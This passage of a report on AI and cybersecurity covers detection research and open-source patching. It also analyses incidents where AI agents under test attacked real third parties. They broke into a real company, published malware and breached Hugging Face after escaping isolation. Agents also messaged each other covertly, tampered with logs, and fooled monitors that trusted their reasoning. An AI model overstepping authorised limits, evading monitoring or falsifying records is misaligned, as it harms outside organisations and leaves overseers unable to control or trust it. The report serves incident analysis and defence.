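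### Designs that come with a proof

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against attacks that were not included in the training. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) describes a detector that does guarantee robustness, but only to a stated set of changes. The design assumes that an attacker can easily add material to a program but cannot easily remove any. It uses features that such additions can only increase, and a classifier whose score never falls when a feature rises. Padding a malicious program therefore cannot make it look less malicious to the detector.

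Let φ(P) be the features of a program P, and let f score those features, with the program labelled malicious if its score is at least τ. A permitted alteration of P produces a program P′ with no feature lower than the same feature of P. If P is labelled malicious, then f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ because f never falls when a feature rises, so P′ is also labelled malicious. The proof holds however many permitted alterations the attacker makes, whereas many guarantees borrowed from image recognition cover only small alterations.

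The guarantee means that a detector can't count anything an attacker could add as evidence that a program is harmless, even though such evidence often distinguishes harmless software from malware. With 40 hand-picked features, the guaranteed neural network had a ROC AUC of 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network using the same features. ROC AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random malicious program as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

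The ordinary network also withstood every attack in the test, so the two looked equally robust. But the test ran eight kinds of attack on 200 pieces of malware, allowing a minute for each, and an attacker with more time might have evaded the ordinary network. Gimenez and colleagues preferred a random forest without a guarantee, which scored 94.6% and withstood 98.5% of the attacks. With a much larger standard set of features, adversarial training produced detectors that withstood about 95% of attacks without losing accuracy.

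The guarantee also fails if an attacker can do something the proof ruled out. The features were hand-picked on the assumption that an attacker lacks the malware's source code and would find it hard to remove things. That assumption does not hold for someone who has a language model rewrite the program from scratch, as Hortea and colleagues did. The researchers' more practical design, ERDALT, learns from examples what attackers can change. It scored 93.0% and withstood 96% of attacks, but like adversarial training it has no guarantee against changes missing from its examples.

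### Writing detection rules

A network detection rule combines a signature with conditions such as the traffic's direction and port, the number that identifies the receiving service. Writing a rule takes knowledge of the attack, the network and the rule language, so a reliable way to generate rules would save scarce specialists a lot of work.

*GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes detection rules from recorded attacks on websites. If no existing rule raises an alert on a new recording, a language model decides whether the attack is new or a variant of a known one. It writes a new rule for a new attack and repairs an existing rule for a variant. The detection software then checks the rule's format and runs it on the recording to confirm that it raises the right alert. A repaired rule must also catch a stored example of the original attack. After repeated failures,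 the system checks again whether the attack is a variant.

The resulting rules caught 95.4% of 216 attacks recorded during a cyber defence exercise and raised no alerts on more than 18,000 samples of harmless traffic. Without the live check, they caught 72.2%, and the detection software rejected 14% of the rules. Three older methods that did not use language models caught at most 20%, largely because they had no more than four examples of each attack to learn from.

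The researchers chose these attacks using an existing public set of rules, so experts could already detect all of them. The result shows that a model can reproduce much of the experts' work from a few examples, but not that it can cover attacks they have missed. The acceptance check uses no harmless traffic, so a rule that was far too broad could in principle pass. The rules later raised no false alarms on 18,000 samples, which is reassuring but can't rule out a rate of one in 6,000. On a network with a million harmless events a day, that rate would produce about 170 false alerts daily.

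*Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well 27 language models generate security rules. The best models got the syntax right in up to about 90% of their rules, often after automatic correction. But when ten security specialists reviewed rules written by one of the best, DeepSeek-R1 70B, they judged only 37.5% of them correct. Asked whether they would deploy a rule as it stood, they answered "no" more than 70% of the time.

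Many of the rules were too general, and one participant expected some to "only give false positives". Others contained plain errors. For example, one watched port 22 for a program that used port 2222, and another was labelled as detecting an attack on one service but matched traffic to a different one. Participants rated the effort needed to fix the rules at 4.25 out of 5 on average, and one said an engineer would first have to research the vulnerability from scratch. On average, they rated their trust in a system that deployed its own rules at 2.0 out of 5 and the need for a human in the loop at 4.3. However, they found the system useful for drafting rules and gathering background on vulnerabilities.

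Only four of the ten reviewers had three or more years' experience with intrusion detection software. Stronger models have appeared since, so the findings about the reviewers may last longer than those about the models. On the smallest network, the reviewers confidently marked 70% of the answers wrong. On the largest, where they had far more information to check, they accepted 60% and were less sure. Di Filippo and colleagues think the less experienced reviewers struggled with the amount of context, because the four experienced ones kept finding faults. Human approval may therefore be least reliable on large networks, where a bad rule can also produce the most false alerts.

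Correct syntax is a poor guide to the quality of a detection rule, whoever checks it. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write such rules from threat reports, gives three times as much weight to how specifically a rule identifies the attack as to correct syntax.

The GRIDAI results can be reconciled with the experts' verdict because GRIDAI had a recording of each attack to test its rules on, while the rules the experts saw came from descriptions of vulnerabilities and published demonstrations of how to exploit them. One of the most experienced participants asked for a tool to measure rules against recorded attacks. A team could make such recordings by running generated attacks in an isolated range, before a real intruder used them. A rule that passed might still miss an intruder who carried out the same attack differently, and the team would have to run it on the hospital's own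 traffic to find out how many false alerts it raised.

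## Damage to systems that were never meant to be targets

An isolated practice network protects outsiders only while the isolation holds. In 2026, AI agents in security tests broke into the systems of several organisations unconnected to the tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations, and at least two of the organisations learned of the intrusion only when the developer contacted them. The operators were all well-meaning, so these cases are the best available evidence on whether well-meaning operators can keep an attack agent on its authorised targets.

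### Anthropic's test exercises

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden secret. The testing company Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not limit where the models could look for the secret.

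Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In four runs it made no progress against the practice target, found a real company online with almost the same name, and attacked that company instead. It took passwords and other credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious damage of the three cases. In a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic adds that in the most aggressive run the model downloaded every user's email address, collected chat histories and deleted an account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

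Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company whose instructions told staff to install a software package that did not exist. The model wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely examine new packages. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. The model had no control over who installed the package, and the damage would have been worse if ordinary programmers had done so.

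In the remaining case, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model, a research model that Anthropic does not plan to release, searched for the target elsewhere, scanned roughly 9,000 other systems and broke into one company's application. There it downloaded files and planted a script for controlling the host machine remotely.

None of this required advanced skill, because the models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults. This supports the sceptics' claim that familiar methods cause most of the damage. The models also did not have to break out of any containment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* includes a correction on that point.

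Anthropic found all three incidents on 24 July, the day after it began looking. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations before publishing, and neither had detected the intrusion. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had also missed them for about three months.

The July search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts that turned out to involve internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the incident went undiscovered until August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its practice target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software blocked the command, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between these attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, gathered credentials, changed settings and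 read one person's personal information.

### What the models did when the targets looked real

The three models in the July report behaved differently once there were signs that they had reached real systems. For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed each run from chosen points with altered information to find out what would have stopped the model.

| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
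|---|---|---|---|
| Its written reasoning about the target | A real company, but part of the exercise | Part of a simulation, despite strong signs to the contrary | Part of a simulation, until it came across a real company's name |
| What it then did | Continued until it lost access | Continued until the session timed out | Stopped |
| What reliably stopped the attack in replays | A note from the operator prohibiting access | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | A sentence placed in its own reasoning, stating that the target was real |

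In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It argued that the models had been misinformed and had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model was the one that had stopped.

The replays undermine both points. Opus 4.7 was not misinformed about its target in any important way. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to attack. When asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that nobody had. In replays without changes, it acted against the real site in about 69% of attempts. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%,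 and nearly all of that activity was reading data rather than altering it.

With Mythos 5, the researchers showed separate copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had acknowledged such signs in its reasoning for about 1% of the pieces. At one point it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable, then persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation. Stronger evidence of a real system affected the model's writing far more than its actions. When the researchers replayed the moment at which it settled on the plan, adding such evidence raised the share of replays in which it mentioned that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, as often as before.

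The research model seems to have stopped partly by luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It may have stopped later in other replays, but one good outcome that rarely repeats is poor evidence that newer models behave better.

Anthropic has since named two faults in the models, "biased reasoning" (reading evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and "recklessness". It also regrets relying in July on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The company is assessing its own products, but the revision makes them look worse, which is a reason to take it seriously. The replays are also limited because each one begins with a transcript already full of the model's earlier attacks, which may make further attacks more likely.

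Better evidence about newer models comes from a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, and models could correctly conclude that they were in a simulation, the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often they would do harm in real use.

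### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a test called ExploitGym, which asks a model to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a secret. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in that service. An unreleased research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

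According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored material in someone's account at another service.

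Agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face itself detected the attack, published an account of it on 16 July and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI understood its own part. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. An internal alert on 19 July started an investigation, which linked the attack to OpenAI's agents the next day.

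OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. In late May one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but decided to let the run continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. The responders repaired and restricted the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The people leading the response did not yet know that the agents were communicating, or understand what that meant.

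OpenAI gives several causes. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, though an unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their environment. Training had sometimes rewarded such probing. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where it was stored, copied it and received a high score. Agents trained to work in teams had also learned to contact one another when they were not supposed to.

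Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' conduct with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their reasoning, the agents generally acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

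METR and OpenAI disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI's technical report says they were looking for solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secrets, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. They had concluded from a published paper about the test that the scorer would reject a secret obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents therefore spent days attacking another company for information that could not have improved their scores.

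METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and it had about 1,300 transcripts to work from. But OpenAI set the dates and questions and could remove confidential material. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion or whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern.

### Other reported cases

OpenAI's agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts before the July attack. On 26 May, agents found six users' access tokens, which work like passwords, exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the platform. One agent then set up a small application there to relay web traffic. This happened in an unrelated research project, and OpenAI has no evidence that the misuse was connected to the later intrusion.

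Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case at AISI that also involved Mythos 5. On 4 August, AISI reported a series of unauthorised actions by the model on the live internet. In this case, the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

### Which explanation fits

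Wrong information about the environment explains part of what happened at Anthropic. A model that has been told it has no internet access has reason to doubt that a website is real, and a fictional company that shares a real company's name is easily confused with it. But Opus 4.7 recognised the company as real and carried on. Wrong information explains even less of what happened at OpenAI, where the agents described Hugging Face in their reasoning as a third party outside their task.

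The incidents at both companies could not have happened without poor isolation. Anthropic believes its own would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and this is surely right. But an open connection explains only how a model could reach a third party's server, not why it attacked what it found there. Anthropic had already noted in July that a human participant who had to go to such lengths to publish a package would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. In the AISI case, the connection was not a fault.

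The remaining explanation, that the model pursues its task beyond the limits set for it, accounts for the most cases. It fits the replays in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real and went ahead anyway, and the agents that kept attacking Hugging Face after noting that they were out of bounds. In nearly every case, the trouble started when the assigned task had become impossible or every attempt at it had failed.

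Neither company found a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, and some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan of the security firm NyxLab says that anyone who gives an AI a goal and leaves the method open should expect it to meet the goal in ways they did not intend.

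The explanations are compatible, since in most of these cases removing any one cause might have prevented the damage. But they lead to different expectations about other settings. If poor isolation were the whole problem, a laboratory could solve it with better engineering, but a hospital could not. An agent that tests Eastmere General has to work on the hospital's real network, which connects to suppliers, laboratories and other hospitals. Its instructions, its permissions and its own conduct together keep it out of those other organizations' systems.

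The sceptics expected accidents much like those existing tools cause, such as a scanner hitting a stranger's system because it was given the wrong address. But a scanner does not look for a similarly named company when the intended target fails, or open accounts to publish malware. The harm so far has been like that of ordinary break-ins, but AI systems have caused it through actions unlike an ordinary tool's mistakes.

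### Precautions for test environments

If false information is the problem, the remedy is simple. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers of unreleased models to list in every prompt which systems and actions are permitted. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. In the replays, a reminder to stay within the named targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it came right before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. An instruction given at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end unless it is repeated.

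To isolate a model under test, Anthropic asks testers to cut off the internet by default and to verify this before every evaluation. The model should first try to break out of the environment under close supervision, preferably inside a second sealed environment. OpenAI is adding independent layers of network control because agents got past its old controls through a service they were allowed to use. These measures are the most valuable ones in a laboratory because they do not rely on the model behaving well to protect outsiders. However, they depend on how well the designers know their own software, and OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody had found. Researchers who studied that incident told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

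If a model does not give up, testers need to give it tasks that can be solved and a way to stop when they can't. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that each challenge has a solution. When its researchers gave the research model a command to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This may be the easiest precaution to take, but it makes measurement less reliable because a model may also abandon a hard task that it could have solved.

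Developers can also train models to accept legitimate obstacles and stop. Anthropic built training tasks that reward this, and trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. It released the version trained without them, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged 4.1. OpenAI is also expanding training that rewards its models for reporting a broken task.

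Live monitoring is useful whatever the cause, because it can end a run before anyone knows why the model misbehaved. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision of 27 June.

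OpenAI's monitors read the models' written reasoning, which worked in retrospect because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers left the reasoning out, the monitor flagged about half. Monitors probably also need to judge actions separately from the reasoning. Both companies have newer monitors that catch the incidents reliably, but they tested these on incidents they already knew about, and future ones may look different.

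### What a count of incidents cannot show

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, or one in 23,500 if we count the six runs involved. After Anthropic's wider search, the total was four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. This rate is lower because the wider search included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking, not because the models behaved differently.

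An operator needs to know how often an agent attacks outsiders when it has the opportunity and has failed at its own task. Calculating that rate requires the number of runs, out of 141,006, that combined an open connection with a target the model could not crack, which Anthropic has not published. If, for illustration, one in a thousand runs met both conditions, that would be 141 runs, and six intrusions among them would be a rate of about 4%. If only 20 runs did, the rate would be 30%.

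The count of incidents is also a minimum. Anthropic began its search because of another company's disclosure, and its first attempt missed a case. Victims cannot report intrusions they do not notice. Opus 4.7 found user accounts at the company it attacked that appeared to come from other capture-the-flag attempts, and Anthropic suspects that other AI systems had left them. The accounts may have come from the other three runs of the same exercise, or from somebody else's agent that no one has reported.

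Nearly all these searches relied on transcripts, which may be wrong. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the recorded result of a command differ from the real one. All were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. The agents were trying to mislead the automatic scorer and seldom showed interest in deceiving people, but an altered record would also mislead a later investigator.

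Some of the bias overstates the risk in ordinary use. Developers had switched off safeguards for these tests, asked the models to attack something and repeated the exercise many thousands of times. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. An ordinary customer's agent is therefore probably much less likely to do this than the test results suggest. This reasoning does not apply to an open-weight model that someone runs without safeguards, and no developer holds the transcripts that would reveal an incident in that case.

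## Whether attackers or defenders gain first

Nobody wanted the agents in those incidents to break into other companies, but criminals and spies do want to break in. The models that could help them can also help defenders find flaws to repair. So far, models have sped up finding flaws much more than repairing them. How much this helps attackers depends on how soon they find the same flaws as defenders.

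### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Before a software flaw stops endangering a hospital like Eastmere General, someone must find it, someone must confirm that it is real, the finder must report it to the software's maintainer, the maintainer must write a fix, and the hospital must install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and work out how to exploit it.

Let F be the time defenders take to find a flaw, and R the time they take over the other four steps. Attackers start searching H days later, take f to find the flaw and then x to turn it into a working attack. The hospital is protected in time if

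F + R < H + f + x

When a model can find flaws within hours, F and f are negligible and the inequality reduces to R < H + x. Models also shorten x, so the defenders need a head start about as long as their repairs take. Suppose the manufacturer of Eastmere's scan viewer needs two weeks to confirm and fix a flaw, and the hospital installs updates every two months. The defenders may then need a head start of about 75 days, however quickly they found the flaw.

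A list of unrepaired flaws protects nobody, but it does no harm unless attackers obtain it or find the same flaws themselves. Different people do find the same ones independently. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Attackers can also learn from a published fix by comparing the old and new versions to see what was wrong. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November that attackers were using language models and agents for this. A hospital that installs updates late may therefore be in more danger after the fix appears than before. Industry convention allows for some delay, with finders usually publishing the details of a flaw 90 days after discovering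 it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner.

### What defenders have found and fixed

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is the best example of all the steps speeding up together. It made 423 security fixes in April 2026, nearly twenty times its 2025 average of 21.5 a month, according to Happe and colleagues, who cite Mozilla's own account. A single release, Firefox 150, contained 271 fixes for flaws that Mozilla found with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla employs people to repair the browser, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, so most of these fixes will have reached users quickly.

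Anthropic's Project Glasswing found many more flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The May and June updates do not give the total number of flaws the partners had repaired. But the May update reports that companies using a separate product, Claude Security, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a less capable public model. Anthropic explains that these companies were mostly fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

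Anthropic itself also searched open-source software and publishes a running count of what happened to its findings. Openwall (2026), which runs security mailing lists, carried the late May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
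| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws waiting for a patch tripled, even though the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%. Maintainers did not patch flaws any faster. Garrity noted that Anthropic's count of patches had reached 421 by late August, so maintainers patched about 3.4 flaws a day between May and August and about 3.1 a day after that. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

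This calculation treats all flaws alike, but maintainers patch a larger share of the serious ones. As of May, they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws, or 14%, more than twice the share for all flaws. Patches for serious flaws took two weeks on average. Some flaws counted as unpatched may also have been fixed, because maintainers do not always announce a fix. Maintainers had also had barely a month to fix flaws reported in October when the November count was taken. Recent reports cannot explain most of the backlog, though. The public ledger held roughly 2,300 reported flaws in late August, and even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, well over half would have gone more than two months without a known fix.

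Much of the time goes into confirming findings. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings from this review to maintainers, partly because it lacked the capacity to report more. It had sent another 3,225 without an independent check, and some of those may be mistakes. Maintainers had released the 629 patches, but Anthropic warns that users may not have installed them.

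Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found something "fishy" in the data in June, since almost nothing had been patched and Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, which allowed Garrity to check some of them. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude placed 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while maintainers placed 51.3% there. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had found a smaller gap by May. They had checked some of the flaws the model considered serious and confirmed the high rating for 62% of them. The total of 10,000 is probably too high if the partners relied on the model's ratings.

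Garrity also found that the ledger listed only 202 fixed flaws when the dashboard showed 421, and that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Garrity, whose employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, took the withdrawals as a reason to doubt how many findings were real. They are weak evidence of that. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that an entry also counts as withdrawn if someone edits it and files it again. According to the same page, the November totals for reported flaws were lower than October's because many reports had turned out to be duplicates. The criticism doesn't change the main finding, since both sides agree that far more flaws have been found than fixed.

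### The work of sorting reports

Maintainers also receive reports from people who have checked nothing. Happe and colleagues write that, over the long term, about 15% of the security reports sent to cURL, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, had been valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5% while the number of reports reached a record, because people were sending plausible text that a language model had made up. Maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading 20, and a false report can take an expert hours to refute.

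The cURL project tried new submission forms, software for spotting AI-written text and checks on reporters' reputations. None of these worked well enough, and in early 2026 it stopped paying bounties for valid reports. People could still report flaws without payment, and the number of reports did not fall.

Then the reports improved. The founder, Daniel Stenberg, was soon spending several hours a day on good ones, and the maintainers had begun using language models themselves. Better models made the reports more useful but did not reduce the maintainers' workload, because somebody still had to repair the flaws. Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

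Even a leading model's findings need checking. Garrity recounts that Mythos reported five supposed vulnerabilities to cURL, of which Stenberg's team accepted one. Three were false and one was an ordinary bug. Five reports to one project are weak evidence of the model's overall accuracy, and the firms that Anthropic hired rated its findings much more favourably. But those firms counted a flaw as real even if the maintainer would never fix it, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code, and maintainers have less reason to use such a lenient standard.

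Overworked maintainers may also approve a bad patch. Happe and colleagues cite research on attackers who hide new vulnerabilities in patches they offer to a project. That research estimated that such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and found that automated defences caught around 62% of these attacks.

### Patching in a hurry

In October 2026 defenders had to rush to repair a serious security problem in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The problem consisted of two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Forlini reported in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had played a key role in identifying the problem.

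PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October, 26 minutes after the public records of the flaws appeared, according to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026). The first known attempts to exploit the flaws had come four days earlier, on 17 October, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Either somebody else had found the flaws or news of them had leaked, so defenders had lost their head start before most website owners knew they had anything to fix.

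The attackers mostly failed to use their chance. Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Five days after disclosure, CrowdSec knew of no public attack code that worked reliably against a standard installation. Exploitation followed, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of it on a large scale. As defined above, x was longer than many people had feared, which gave website owners time.

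They also had to interrupt services to gain the time. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October, and that Japanese banks were among the organisations that disconnected services. Some organisations could not install the fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix. A hospital whose appointment system needs one of those versions has to replace or rewrite it, pay someone for an unofficial repair, or put other protection in front of it.

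In November a series of outages led many people to suspect AI. Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, and two days later a fault in the US aviation authority's network grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had trouble the following week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or any link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer.

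Evidence links one case to AI-driven patching. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that repairs made after the PHP alert had left some of the NSA's systems unable to restart, but the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. The Associated Press also attributes some limited outages and delays to the PHP repairs. The November failures are therefore poor evidence that AI is making computer systems collapse, but they do show that repairs can disrupt services, which a count of patches does not measure. Testing an update for a month leaves systems exposed for that month, while installing it overnight may take down the service it was meant to protect.

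### What attackers have done with the models

Most of the people in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's misuse reports used AI to do familiar work faster: gathering information on targets, writing and debugging malicious software, and composing phishing messages. More recently, some have handed whole tasks to AI. In June 2025, OpenAI saw attackers starting to look into automated penetration testing. By November 2026, Google was describing criminals who were "moving beyond basic prompting" to agents. Happe and colleagues cite a case in which an openly available agent program hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance autonomously.

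These reports cover only the activity that each company noticed on its own models. They leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model at home, and they may miss a careful attacker who splits a request into pieces that look harmless. They are good evidence that misuse occurs and of the forms it often takes, but not of how much of it there is.

JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig described in July 2026, is the best-known case of an agent committing a crime. Paganini (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER* that the agent broke into a server, collected credentials and moved to a second system, where it encrypted a database and destroyed data. When a step failed, the agent tried something else. Sysdig considers it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from beginning to end.

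JadePuffer got in through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, that had been on record since 2025. It also exploited a flaw catalogued in 2021, according to WatchGuard's *Ransomware* entry on the case. Installing existing fixes would have closed both routes. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports that Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, thinks a person still directed the model and seemed to have little skill. The attack kept no keys for unlocking the victim's data and gave no bitcoin address for the ransom.

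Sysdig and Expel could both be right, since a person can choose the goal and leave every later step to the agent. The attack's poor workmanship is only partly reassuring, because this victim could not have recovered the data even by paying. A competent gang has a reason to restore data after payment, since future victims will not pay otherwise. If agents let unskilled people launch ransomware, there may be more attacks that destroy data and earn nothing. One case is not enough to tell whether that is happening, and almost everything known about this one comes from Sysdig, which sells security products.

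An attack can be new because it exploits an unreported flaw or because it uses a technique that nobody has seen before. JadePuffer did neither. The PHP attempts before 21 October targeted an unreported flaw, but running code on a badly protected web server is an old aim. The clearest recent examples of AI agents finding and exploiting unknown flaws come from laboratories' own tests, including the one that ended at Hugging Face. Publicly documented cases of deliberate misuse mostly involve known methods carried out faster or by people who could not have managed them alone.

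Faster versions of familiar attacks make it more urgent for a hospital to install software fixes, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Installing fixes won't stop an attack on an unreported flaw, so the hospital then depends on limiting what an intruder can reach and noticing the intrusion early.

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) gave much the same advice in June 2026. In a joint statement, they told business leaders that AI was speeding up attacks and shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited. They expected the most advanced models to exceed the industry's expectations and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They did not present their recommendations as new; these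 included patching faster, replacing unsupported systems and rehearsing the response to a break-in.

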